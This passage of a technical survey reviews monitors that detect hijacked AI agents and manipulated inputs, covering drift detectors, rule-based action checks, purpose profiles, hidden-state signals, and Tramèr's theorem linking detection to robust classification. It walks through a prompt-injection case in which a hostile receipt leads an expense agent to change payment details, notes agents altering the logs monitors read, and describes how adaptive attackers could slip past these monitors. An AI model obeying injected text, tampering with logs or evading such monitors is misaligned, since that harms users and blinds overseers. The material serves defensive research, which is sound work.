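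As a live monitor, RGE detected prefix-paired drift with an F1 above 93 per cent in all three fields when it used GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B. It left at least 95.8 per cent of harmless runs unflagged. There were only 80 harmless runs across the three fields, so one false alarm changes a field's figure by about four percentage points. He and colleagues also tested the monitor by keeping each run the same and changing its task. The monitor's scores rose as they should, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 using Qwen3.5-9B.

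RGE did much worse on another 87 runs, in which the agent appeared to make progress but left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or continued after finishing. F1 scores ranged from 0 to 98.4 per cent, with a median of 18.2. The best result came from desktop tasks, where a visible change usually shows that the task is complete. In financial and clinical work, which mostly involves reading, a careful second check and a pointless one can look the same in the log. An expense agent that records each completed check in a database would be easier to monitor than one that only reports having checked.

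### Action graphs and fixed rules

A company that knows which actions belong in a task can write rules instead of training a detector. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Graphectory, a representation that makes such rules easier to check. It represents each distinct action as a point, with an arrow to the action that follows. When the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to an existing point, so loops are easy to find. A companion representation reduces the run to a sequence of phases. For a programming agent, these are finding a bug, patching it and validating the patch.

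*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that applies fixed rules to these graphs during a run. LivePlan checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the agent tries to submit a patch without validating it, or gets stuck in a loop, LivePlan blocks the action and gives advice. It allows less serious problems, such as more than seven consecutive steps in one phase, but still gives advice. Checking the rules takes a few milliseconds, and LivePlan uses a language model only to help with the advice.

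LivePlan raised the share of tasks that three programming agents solved on a difficult benchmark by 5.5 to 15.2 percentage points. These tests involved ordinary coding failures, with no attacks. The rules led LivePlan to consult its advice model in 83 to 94 per cent of runs on that benchmark. That rate may be acceptable for coding advice, but a security team could not investigate so many alarms.

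An expense agent would need stricter rules aimed at attacks. A rule against changing payment records while approving a claim would block step 4 without needing any examples of attacks. It would also block a change Dana had requested, unless the rule took her request into account. If the small print had instead caused the agent to approve an excessive claim, the agent would have taken its usual actions in the usual order, and a rule about their order would miss the attack.

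### A lasting profile of the agent's purpose

Checking an agent's actions against the user's request isn't enough, because users can misuse agents too. If Dana asks the expense agent for her colleagues' salaries, an agent that reveals them is doing what she asked. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, therefore judge actions against a profile of what the company deployed the agent to do.

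A language model extracts the profile from the company's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, company policy overrides the role description, which overrides the configuration. The profile covers the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. For the expense agent, it might allow changes to a payment record only at the employee's own request. The company needs a new profile only when the policies or the configuration change.

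Copty and colleagues at Microsoft distinguish intent drift from an attempt to cause it. A hostile receipt is an attempt. Drift occurs only if the agent's behaviour then violates the profile, so an injection the agent refuses does not count as drift.

The test of the profile used 10,536 runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agents, where a program checks whether each one achieved the injected goal. Attacks succeeded in 2,480 runs. All four monitors in the table used GPT-4o, and TPR and precision are measured at a threshold of 0.5.

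| What the monitor compares the run with | AUROC | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| The purpose profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |

The profile monitor has the highest AUROC, but AlignmentCheck, an existing open-source monitor, looks better at this threshold. Judging by the figures, the FPR is about 1 per cent for AlignmentCheck and 9 per cent for the profile monitor. AlignmentCheck seems to give most attacks very high scores and the rest very low ones, which lowers its AUROC. Copty and colleagues report that the profile monitor does better across most of the ROC curve, including at low FPRs, so it may only need a higher threshold.

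This test provides little evidence about false alarms in everyday work, because only 97 of the runs contained no attack and the other negative cases were failed attacks. AgentDojo also assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it cannot test the main advantage of a profile. Copty and colleagues tested that separately on 887 generated requests. When a classifier received the profile instead of the raw documents, its F1 for detecting requests outside the agent's purpose rose from 8 to 76 per cent. However, language models wrote and screened the requests, and the company policies were short invented summaries.

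### Hidden states from turn to turn

A company that runs its own model can also follow its hidden states through a conversation. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, took one hidden state h per turn, at the last token of the user's input and always from the same layer. The change from one turn to the next is vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and what they call temporal curvature is

κₜ = cos(vₜ, vₜ₋₁)

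A value near 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and a value near −1 means it has reversed. If the states are (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 1), the changes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), so κ is first 0.71 and then −0.71. Liang and colleagues also measured the variance slope, which is positive if the states spread out as the conversation gets longer and negative if they contract.

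They compared correct and failed attempts at mathematics, coding, airline and retail tasks. In all six combinations of task and model they report, the average κ was 0.03 to 0.15 lower for failed attempts. Correct attempts had higher variance slopes, but the difference was not statistically significant for either airline combination.

When Liang and colleagues used these signals to decide when the model should reason at greater length, average success on the airline and retail tasks rose from 24.1 to 39.6 per cent. Extended reasoning on just the first two turns, which the signal-based versions also used, gives an average of about 35 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the signals. One version triggered extra reasoning when the variance slope was high, although failed attempts had lower slopes. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the signals identify the turns where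 something goes wrong.

Liang and colleagues did not test whether either signal detects attacks, though they propose detecting multi-turn jailbreaks as future work. An agent's hidden states might change as smoothly when it competently carries out an attacker's instructions as when it does its assigned job, so a signal that detects failure may not detect manipulation.

### Early alarms and certain alarms

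For Dana's claim, the earliest useful alarm is at step 3, when the hostile text arrives. It isn't yet clear whether the agent will obey the text, so an alarm here would also interrupt agents that were about to ignore it. When the agent proposes step 4, the evidence is much stronger and the change can still be prevented. After the change is made, the evidence is stronger still, but Dana's next payment may already be going to the attacker.

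| Monitor | What it needs | When it judged the run in tests | Attacks in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | Log, stated reasoning, known contacts | After the run | Fixed injections |
| RGE | Log, task, language model | After each step | Fixed runs with drift |
| LivePlan | Log, proposed action, rules | Before each action | None |
| Purpose profile | Log, policies, language model | After the run | Fixed injections |
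| Hidden states across turns | Hidden states | Before the agent acts in each turn | None |

DriftNet could in principle evaluate a run still in progress, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it only on complete logs. Its published accuracy may not hold for unfinished runs, because the monitor would lack the later steps that help it label earlier ones. RGE works during the run, but it processes an action only together with its result, so its alarm comes too late to stop that action.

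Interrupting an agent can also make it fail. Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan's rules with a language model that gave advice every five steps. With the regular advice, each agent failed 11 to 17 tasks that it had originally solved, compared with 2 to 7 with LivePlan. Some of these failures were due to chance differences between runs, but poor advice caused others.

It makes sense to set the alarm threshold by how easily the company can undo the action. After a weak alarm, an expense agent could keep reading while the program holds back any payment or change of bank details until a stronger check is complete. A monitor that needs the whole log, such as DriftNet, can then help investigators find what else the agent changed.

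None of the main experiments on these five monitors used an adaptive attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker who knew DriftNet could favour actions that its contact features do not register, as in most of the attacks it missed. RGE and the profile monitor may have a different weakness, because the language models they depend on read the same hostile text as the agent. Agents may also alter the logs that most of these monitors read, as METR found. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares published studies of such detectors and reports that only one, on a detector called Praetor, included adaptive attackers.

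## Scoring, control and vision systems, and a theorem on the limits of detection

A credit-scoring model's input is a list of numbers, and so is a digital image. An evaluator can therefore measure the distance between two inputs and limit how much an attacker may change. Both are much harder with a job application or an agent's log. A clear measure of distance also makes it possible to prove limits on how well any detector could work.

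### Similar inputs, different decisions

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor called Clemont that compares a system's decisions with one another. It stores every input together with the decision that followed. It raises an alarm when a new input x and a stored input x′ satisfy

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and d(D(x), D(x′)) > δ

where D(x) is the decision on x, the two distances apply to inputs and to decisions, and the operator chooses the limits ε and δ. In words, two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. The monitor needs no hidden states, so it also works for a company that rents its model.

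Suppose a bank converts each applicant's income, debt and time in their job into numbers between 0 and 1. The distance between two applicants is the largest difference in any one of these numbers, and ε is 0.16, the value that Gupta and colleagues used for decisions about people. The model approves Ana, whose application is (0.42, 0.30, 0.50), and later rejects Ben, whose application is (0.45, 0.28, 0.40). The differences are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.10. This is less than ε, so the applications count as similar. Because the decisions are opposite, the monitor raises an alarm and shows a reviewer Ana's case next to Ben's. If the model then rejects Carla, whose application is (0.42, 0.50, 0.50), the monitor raises no alarm, because her debt differs from Ana's by 0.20, which is more than ε.

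The alarm doesn't show which decision was wrong, if either was. Ana may have understated her debts, or the model may have treated Ben unfairly. Or both decisions may have been reasonable, with the bank's cut-off lying between the two applicants. Any rule with a cut-off will approve somebody just above it and reject somebody just below it, so some alarms are unavoidable.

The monitor has a large gap as a detector of manipulation because it must receive both inputs before it can compare them. If Ana lies about her debts and nobody with similar numbers applies, it raises no alarm. It should do better against an attacker who repeatedly makes small changes to an application until the decision changes, since this produces two similar inputs with different decisions. An attacker who runs this search on a substitute model avoids leaving that evidence.

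The absence of alarms is also weak evidence that a model treats similar inputs alike. A model that does will never trigger an alarm, but a model that doesn't may not have triggered one yet, because it has not yet received a pair of similar inputs that it treats differently.

### What the comparison costs and finds

The simplest search compares each new input with every stored one, so its running time grows with both the number of past decisions and the number of features. Gupta and colleagues also tried faster searches for long runs. A k-d tree repeatedly splits the space of past inputs in two, so the monitor can skip most branches. Rebuilding the tree after each decision would take too long, so the monitor keeps recent decisions in a short list, checks them one by one, and adds them to the tree in batches. Another method divides the range of each feature into intervals of width ε. Two similar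 inputs must fall into the same or neighbouring intervals on every feature, so the monitor calculates exact distances only for past inputs that meet this condition.

At the sizes tested on real models, the simplest search was usually the fastest. On Adult, a set of 48,800 census records with 15 features, it took 0.69 milliseconds per decision and used 250 megabytes of memory on a laptop. Photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, have about 150,500 numbers each. With 10,000 photographs, the search took 0.26 seconds per image and used 64 gigabytes of memory. A lender could easily run this monitor, but a company that checks video would have to compress each frame first.

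For images, Gupta and colleagues used models from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the monitor reported violations at a rate of 0.948 for an ordinary model and 0.196 for one trained to resist attacks. On ImageNet, the rates were 0.767 and 0.186. These figures are almost certainly fractions, although the published results label them as percentages. RobustBench lists the ordinary CIFAR-10 model as correct on 94.78 per cent of unaltered images and on none under attack, so an attack should change its classification of about 95 per cent of all images.

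The monitor's results on decisions about people vary widely. In tests with no attacker present on COMPAS, a set of criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending, it flagged 1.8 per cent of decisions by one ordinary model and 55.4 per cent by another. Training for fairness reduced these rates to 0.2 and 40.6 per cent. If a lender's model behaved like the second one, the monitor would raise so many alarms that a manipulated application could easily go unnoticed among them. The lender would need a more consistent model before this monitor could help it find manipulation.

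Clemont can also measure the distance between embeddings, which makes it a semantic monitor. Gupta and colleagues tested this on damaged photographs and found that heavier damage usually led to fewer alarms. They suspect that heavy damage moves a photograph's embedding more than ε away from the original's, so the monitor no longer treats the two as similar. An attacker could avoid an alarm in the same way by making a larger change. Raising ε would catch more of these cases, but the monitor would also compare photographs that have little in common. Gupta and colleagues plan a version for spam filters that compares verdicts on texts with similar meanings.

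### Safety rules for an artificial pancreas

In a control system, each decision affects the next input. For example, an artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose, calculates a dose of insulin and commands a pump to deliver it. A safety monitor can check the proposed command against recent measurements and block it if the monitor predicts that glucose will become dangerously high or low.

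In an early study of such monitors, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether medical knowledge makes a learned monitor harder to mislead. They wrote 12 rules for unsafe commands. According to one of these, a command is unsafe if glucose is below 70 and the insulin does not stop. During training, the monitor received a penalty whenever it disagreed with the rules:

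loss = ordinary loss + w × |y − r|

Here y is the monitor's output, where 1 means unsafe. The value r is 1 if any rule classes the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight given to the rules. If y is 0.2, r is 1 and w is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The tests simulated 20 patients with two kinds of controller. Zhou and colleagues added either random noise or small changes calculated from the monitor's parameters. In one example, a tiny calculated change moved an ordinary monitor from 93 per cent confidence that a command was unsafe to 99.98 per cent confidence that it was safe.

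The main measure is robustness error, the share of verdicts that change when the input does. Adding the rules reduced it by up to 54.2 per cent on average under attack and by up to 22.2 per cent with random noise. These are relative reductions, so the larger one would lower a robustness error of 0.40 to about 0.18. Robustness error doesn't measure whether verdicts are correct. A monitor that called every command safe would have a robustness error of zero, so accuracy matters as well.

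| Monitor | F1 with the first controller | F1 with the second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Network with memory | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Network with memory, trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These scores are for unaltered inputs. The rules improved the simple network but made the network with memory less accurate, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gain in robustness did not reduce accuracy. A builder would have to decide whether fewer changed verdicts under attack justify more missed hazards or false alarms when there is no attack.

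The attack took only one calculated step, so an attack with more steps would probably do better. The attack was less effective when the attacker had less access. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the changes on a substitute monitor, the robustness error of the ordinary network with memory stayed below 0.23, about half its value when the attacker had full access.

### Altered images in robot vision

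The 2026 evidence on robot vision is weaker. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) measured how much the same type of one-step attack damages segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class, such as road or pedestrian. The metric, mean overlap, is the area where the predicted and reference regions for a class coincide, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over the classes. It fell from 1.00 without an attack to 0.48 at the weakest attack setting and 0.10 at the strongest. Since no segmentation model is perfect, the score of 1.00 suggests that the reference was the model's own output on the unaltered image.

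This is evidence that small changes can ruin a robot's view of a scene. Sharawy and colleagues also claim that their detector separates altered images from originals, but they report neither a TPR nor an FPR and did not test an adaptive attack. They describe training a classifier on about 100 classes, then copying the weights of the first two classes to create the detector's two outputs. That copying step would not train the network to recognize altered images. Their validation accuracies for the first ten rounds of training are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which suggests that they used very few images.

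### Distance and density detectors

Builders of image classifiers tried geometric monitors several years before most of the language-model monitors above appeared. The classifier turns an image into a list of features, much like a language model's hidden state, and the monitor checks whether the list looks normal.

Lee and colleagues based a 2018 detector on the Mahalanobis distance, which TrajGuard also uses. If the features vary independently, the distance of a list h from the average μ of a class is

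d = √((h₁ − μ₁)²/s₁² + (h₂ − μ₂)²/s₂² + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the standard deviations of the features within the class. Suppose the average is (0, 0) and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average on a map, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The second point is much more suspicious, because ordinary images rarely vary that much in that feature.

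Density detectors, such as one from 2017 by Feinman and colleagues, estimate how many training images of the predicted class lie near a new image, and flag the new image if there are few.

Ma and colleagues (2018) instead used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours, the points lie roughly along a line, and the dimensionality is 1. If the number quadruples, they lie roughly on a surface, and the dimensionality is 2. The detector uses the fact that altered images tend to have a higher dimensionality than ordinary ones, because the alteration pushes them away from the thin region that real images occupy.

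Later re-evaluations with stronger attacks defeated many detectors from this period.

### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a theorem that helps to explain these failures. A detector robust to changes of size e can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size e/2, though the classifier is extremely slow. Many researchers had assumed that noticing an altered image is much easier than classifying it correctly.

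A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x up to size e if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within distance e of x, either gives the correct class or rejects the image. The new classifier, which never rejects anything, handles an incoming image z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, output the class it gives.
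2. If the detector rejects z, search all images within distance e/2 of z for one that it accepts, and output the class of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x up to size e, and an attacker has changed x into z, where d(x, z) is at most e/2. If the detector accepts z, the class it assigns is correct, because z is within e of x. If the detector rejects z, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x.

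The search may find some other accepted image, x′, before it reaches x. The triangle inequality says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

This puts x′ within e of x. Every image within that distance that the detector accepts has the correct class, so x′ does too. The new classifier is therefore right about z in every case, which completes the proof.

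For example, if x is 0 on a number line, e is 8 and z is 4, the search covers the numbers from 0 to 8, all within 8 of x. If z were 6, the search would run from 2 to 10 and could return a point outside the region where the detector is reliable. This is why the guarantee for the classifier covers only half the distance.

The proof applies to each image separately. A detector that is robust to perturbations up to size e on 90 per cent of images therefore gives a classifier that is robust to perturbations up to size e/2 on at least 90 per cent of images.

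### The analogy with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction with codes that protect messages from noise. A simple code sends each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver knows there was an error.

To correct the error, the receiver chooses the valid message that differs from the received one in the fewest places. This works for 010, which is one flip from 000 and two from 111. If noise flips two bits of 000 and produces 011, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. The code can detect two errors but correct only one.

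A rejected image is like an invalid message, and searching for a nearby accepted image is like choosing the nearest valid message. In both cases, a system that can detect changes up to some size can correct changes up to half that size.

### Why a slow classifier matters

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each can move up or down by as many as four steps, it has at most nine possible values, so the search could cover 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

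The theorem would tell us little if such unlimited computing made a robust classifier easy to build. Tramèr accepts that it might, and that the question is open, but gives reasons to doubt it. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing does. On CIFAR-10, training can already make a classifier fully robust on its own training images, but this robustness does not fully carry over to new ones. The construction also uses its extra computing only after training, which should help less than unlimited computing during training would.

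Conversely, a classifier robust to changes of size e/2 yields a slow detector robust to changes of size e. The detector rejects an image z if any image within e/2 of z gets a different class. Suppose an attacker changes an image x by up to e to produce z, and the detector accepts z with the wrong class. Then every image within e/2 of z gets that same wrong class, including the midpoint between x and z. But the midpoint is also within e/2 of x, where the robust classifier gives the correct class, so the attack is impossible. The detector's practical drawback is that it also rejects unaltered images close to a boundary between classes.

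Some defences come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy under attack, so they can be compared regardless of how well anyone has attacked them. The best such classifier that Tramèr cites had a proven accuracy of 39 per cent on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector from a different group had 37 per cent for changes of up to 8/255. When the changes were twice as large, the classifier had 33 per cent at 8/255 and the detector had 32 per cent at 16/255. These results closely match the factor of two in the theorem.

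### Checking a published claim

A change of 8/255 lets an attacker move each colour value by at most eight steps. Suppose a paper claims that its detector correctly handles 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under such changes. If this is true, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with 90 per cent accuracy under changes of 4/255. The best such accuracy Tramèr knew of in 2022 was about 79 per cent, for models trained without outside data. The paper would therefore be implicitly claiming a breakthrough in classification.

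Most papers report a TPR and an FPR rather than this combined accuracy. Tramèr converts them with a cautious formula:

accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − FPR − (1 − TPR) − error rate on unaltered images

A detector by Raghuram and colleagues had an FPR of 20 per cent, a TPR of 81 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.56. Tramèr left out papers that report only an AUROC, because an AUROC alone gives no usable bound.

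He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table lists six of the 14, including those by Miller and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues. Sizes not written as fractions are straight-line distances over all the values in an image.

| Detector | Images | Size of change | Implied accuracy at half that size | Best classifier then known |
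|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma (2018) | Handwritten digits | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Lee (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman (2017) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Roth (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the best known, which is true of most of the 12. Two exceed the record by smaller margins, Feinman's detector by seven percentage points and another, on ImageNet, by two (7 against 5 per cent). Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works either. Roth's detector passes because its claimed performance is below the record.

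Most implausible claims come from researchers who tested only static attacks. Their figures may be accurate for those attacks, and the contradiction arises only when a reader takes them as a guarantee against every change of a given size. Raghuram's detector is one of the exceptions, since it was tested against adaptive attacks. On handwritten digits, however, the allowed change was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could have turned one digit into another, so the good result suggests that the attack was too weak.

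The record for classifiers has risen slowly since. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers under changes of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The leading model in April 2026 was correct on 93.68 per cent of unaltered images and 73.71 per cent under attack. The best entry from 2021 scored 66.56 per cent under attack. Lee's claim from 2018 implies 81 per cent accuracy at 10/255, which would beat even the current record, because a classifier that withstands changes of that size also withstands smaller ones.

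An evaluator can use this record to check a new detector directly if the detector is claimed to work for changes of up to 16/255. With a TPR of 95 per cent, an FPR of 5 per cent and an error rate of 6 per cent, the formula and theorem imply a classifier with at least 84 per cent accuracy at 8/255, which is at least ten points above the record. The evaluator should then ask for a test against a much stronger attack before believing the claim.

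Even the scores listed on RobustBench can be too high. One entry, which combines a neural network with a differential equation, scored 71.28 per cent on the standard attacks, but a further attack reduced this to 64.20 per cent.

### Where the theorem stops

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, which some natural measures of an attack's size do not satisfy. Tramèr gives the example of an attacker who covers part of an image with a patch, where the attack's size is the size of the patch. Suppose a small patch in the top left corner changes x into z, and another in the bottom right corner changes z into x′. A single patch that changes x directly into x′ must cover almost the whole image, so it is much larger than the two small patches combined.

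The same problem affects 1 − cos, the distance that EEG-Defender uses between hidden states. If three vectors point at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from each to the next is about 0.29, but the distance from the first to the last is 1. The angle satisfies the triangle inequality, so a builder could use that instead.

The distance must also limit what the attacker can do. This is a reasonable assumption for the artificial pancreas, because Zhou and colleagues consider only changes small enough to escape the other checks on the sensors. It is less reasonable for a loan application if the bank doesn't verify income, since the applicant can then enter any number. If the bank verifies income to within 5 per cent, it can use that margin as the limit for income.

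Attacks in language have no agreed distance of this kind. The number of changed characters satisfies the triangle inequality, but an application-writing service can rewrite the whole document, so it is not limited to a few changes. Embedding distance handles rewording better, but adding "not" to a text may barely move its embedding. The correct verdict could then change within the allowed distance, and no detector could be robust on that text. Many jailbreaks are not small changes to a harmless text, so there may be no original to measure from.

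A claim to detect 95 per cent of jailbreaks may therefore be as implausible as the early claims about images, but this theorem cannot show this, because there are no results for robust classifiers at half the distance to compare the claim with. The builder has to test the monitor against attackers who adapt to it.

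## Setting the threshold and checking what the monitor has learned

Harmless cases are the best basis for a monitor's alarm threshold, because an operator can collect thousands of them, while the attacks that matter most may be ones nobody has seen yet.

### A threshold from harmless data

The operator first chooses an acceptable FPR, then runs the monitor on harmless cases that were not used to train it. Suppose the hiring company scores 1,000 honest applications and accepts an FPR of 1 per cent. It sorts the scores and puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest, so that ten of the 1,000 would raise an alarm. The company uses examples of attacks only after this step, to measure the TPR at that threshold.

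The sample has to be large enough for the chosen rate. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, only one of the 1,000 applications would score above the threshold, so a single odd application could shift the threshold a lot. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Seeing none in 1,000 cases is good evidence only that the FPR is below 0.3 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases with no false alarms.

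When a threshold is set on a small sample, the actual false positive rate (FPR) can differ noticeably from the target, even when the target is higher. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds of five detectors on 200 harmless prompts, aiming for an FPR of 5 per cent. On new harmless prompts, the actual FPR was between 3 and 9 per cent.

A threshold set for one application may also be wrong for another. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, set thresholds for several probes so that each flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary tool outputs an agent read in some applications. In other applications, the same thresholds flagged between 1 and 11 per cent. Resetting them on traffic from those applications reduced the range to 1 to 3 per cent.

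However, live traffic may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. Suppose applicants have manipulated 2 per cent of applications, and these score higher than every honest one. A threshold that flags the top 1 per cent of this traffic would miss half the attacks. The company should have people check at least the highest-scoring applications before it uses the traffic to set a threshold.

An operator with labelled attacks can instead assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security a weight of 2.

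Suppose one threshold flags 0.5 per cent of ordinary requests and misses 20 per cent of attacks, while a lower one flags 2 per cent and misses 10 per cent. If we leave out the security questions, the weighted errors are (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 20)/55 ≈ 2.3 and (50 × 2 + 5 × 10)/55 ≈ 2.7. The first threshold has the lower weighted error, although it misses twice as many attacks.

### When attacks are rare

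Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile. A monitor with a TPR of 95 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent catches 95 attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 527 is real. If reviewers spend two minutes on each alarm, they need about 1,670 hours to find those 95 attacks. With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 is real.

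The second monitor may not be achievable, because lowering the FPR normally lowers the TPR too. The table applies MTK's published rates for GCG attacks to the same million requests.

| FPR | TPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 93 | 49,995 | 1 in 539 |
| 1% | 74% | 74 | 9,999 | 1 in 136 |
| 0.1% | 19% | 19 | 1,000 | 1 in 54 |

In general,

false alarms per real alarm = (FPR / TPR) × (harmless requests / hostile requests)

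In this example, a monitor with a TPR of 95 per cent would need an FPR of about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real.

AUROC carries almost no information about performance at such low false positive rates (FPRs). The range of FPRs below 0.1 per cent takes up only 0.001 of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so it contributes at most 0.001 to the area under the curve. A monitor could therefore have an AUROC of 0.999 and catch no attacks at an FPR below 0.1 per cent.

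The share of tool outputs that carry an attack varies a lot between systems. Kale and Vishwanath assume 1 per cent, which they describe as close to an estimate for résumés and higher than estimates for web pages. At that share, about one in six alarms would be real for a monitor with a TPR of 95 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent. A company that screens job applications might accept this, but one whose agent reads the open web probably could not.

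### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A false positive rate measured on everyday requests can be far lower than the rate for users whose harmless work involves dangerous subjects. Zhang and colleagues call these users' requests pseudo-malicious prompts. One example is a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds of eight detectors to give a false positive rate of 5 per cent on ordinary prompts, then ran them on 500 pseudo-malicious prompts and 500 GCG jailbreaks. GradCuff and GradSafe use gradients, which measure how a quantity the model computes would respond to small changes. SmoothLLM alters copies of the prompt and compares the answers. The last two columns give the results after Zhang and colleagues added pseudo-malicious prompts, labelled harmless, to each detector's training data.

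| Detector | TPR | FPR, ordinary | FPR, pseudo-malicious | TPR after adding | FPR, pseudo-malicious, after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
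| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |

SelfDefend had the highest TPR and by far the most false alarms on pseudo-malicious prompts. If a tenth of a company's requests were pseudo-malicious, SelfDefend's overall FPR would be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 55 = 9.1 per cent, nearly twice the 5 per cent the threshold was meant to give.

MTK's 2 per cent false-alarm rate looks less impressive because the 200 pseudo-malicious prompts in its reference bank came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test. It is better compared with the last two columns, where the other seven detectors also had the extra prompts. All seven raised fewer false alarms, but six also caught fewer attacks. SelfDefend kept its TPR but still had a false-alarm rate of 26 per cent.

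Zhang and colleagues conclude that MTK's advantage comes from how it represents prompts and not only from its data. The results support this for most of the detectors they compared with MTK, but they didn't test a version of MTK without pseudo-malicious prompts in its bank. Before SmoothLLM received any extra prompts, it already matched MTK's TPR and had an FPR of only 4 per cent, which differed from MTK's by about ten prompts in 500. However, SmoothLLM did much worse on many of the other attacks.

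The test also leaves out the hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues used only pseudo-malicious prompts that the model had not refused. They argue that a detector based on the model's internal state could not recognise the others as harmless. The 2 per cent therefore does not include users whose harmless requests the model refuses.

### A probe that had learned the conversation

A monitor can pass tests on new attacks and new harmless cases while detecting something other than the attack. Kale and Vishwanath found this in probes that look for indirect prompt injection by reading an agent's hidden states just after it receives a tool's output. The probes are meant to be a first filter that uses little compute and sends suspicious outputs to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath say Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

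Dong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for linear probes of this type. Kale and Vishwanath applied the same method to six open models, collecting about 23,000 runs per model in AgentDojo. In the usual evaluation, their probes reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00.

They then trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as how many steps the agent had taken and how long the latest tool output was. This classifier had no access to the model or the text. Its AUROC in the same evaluation was 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones.

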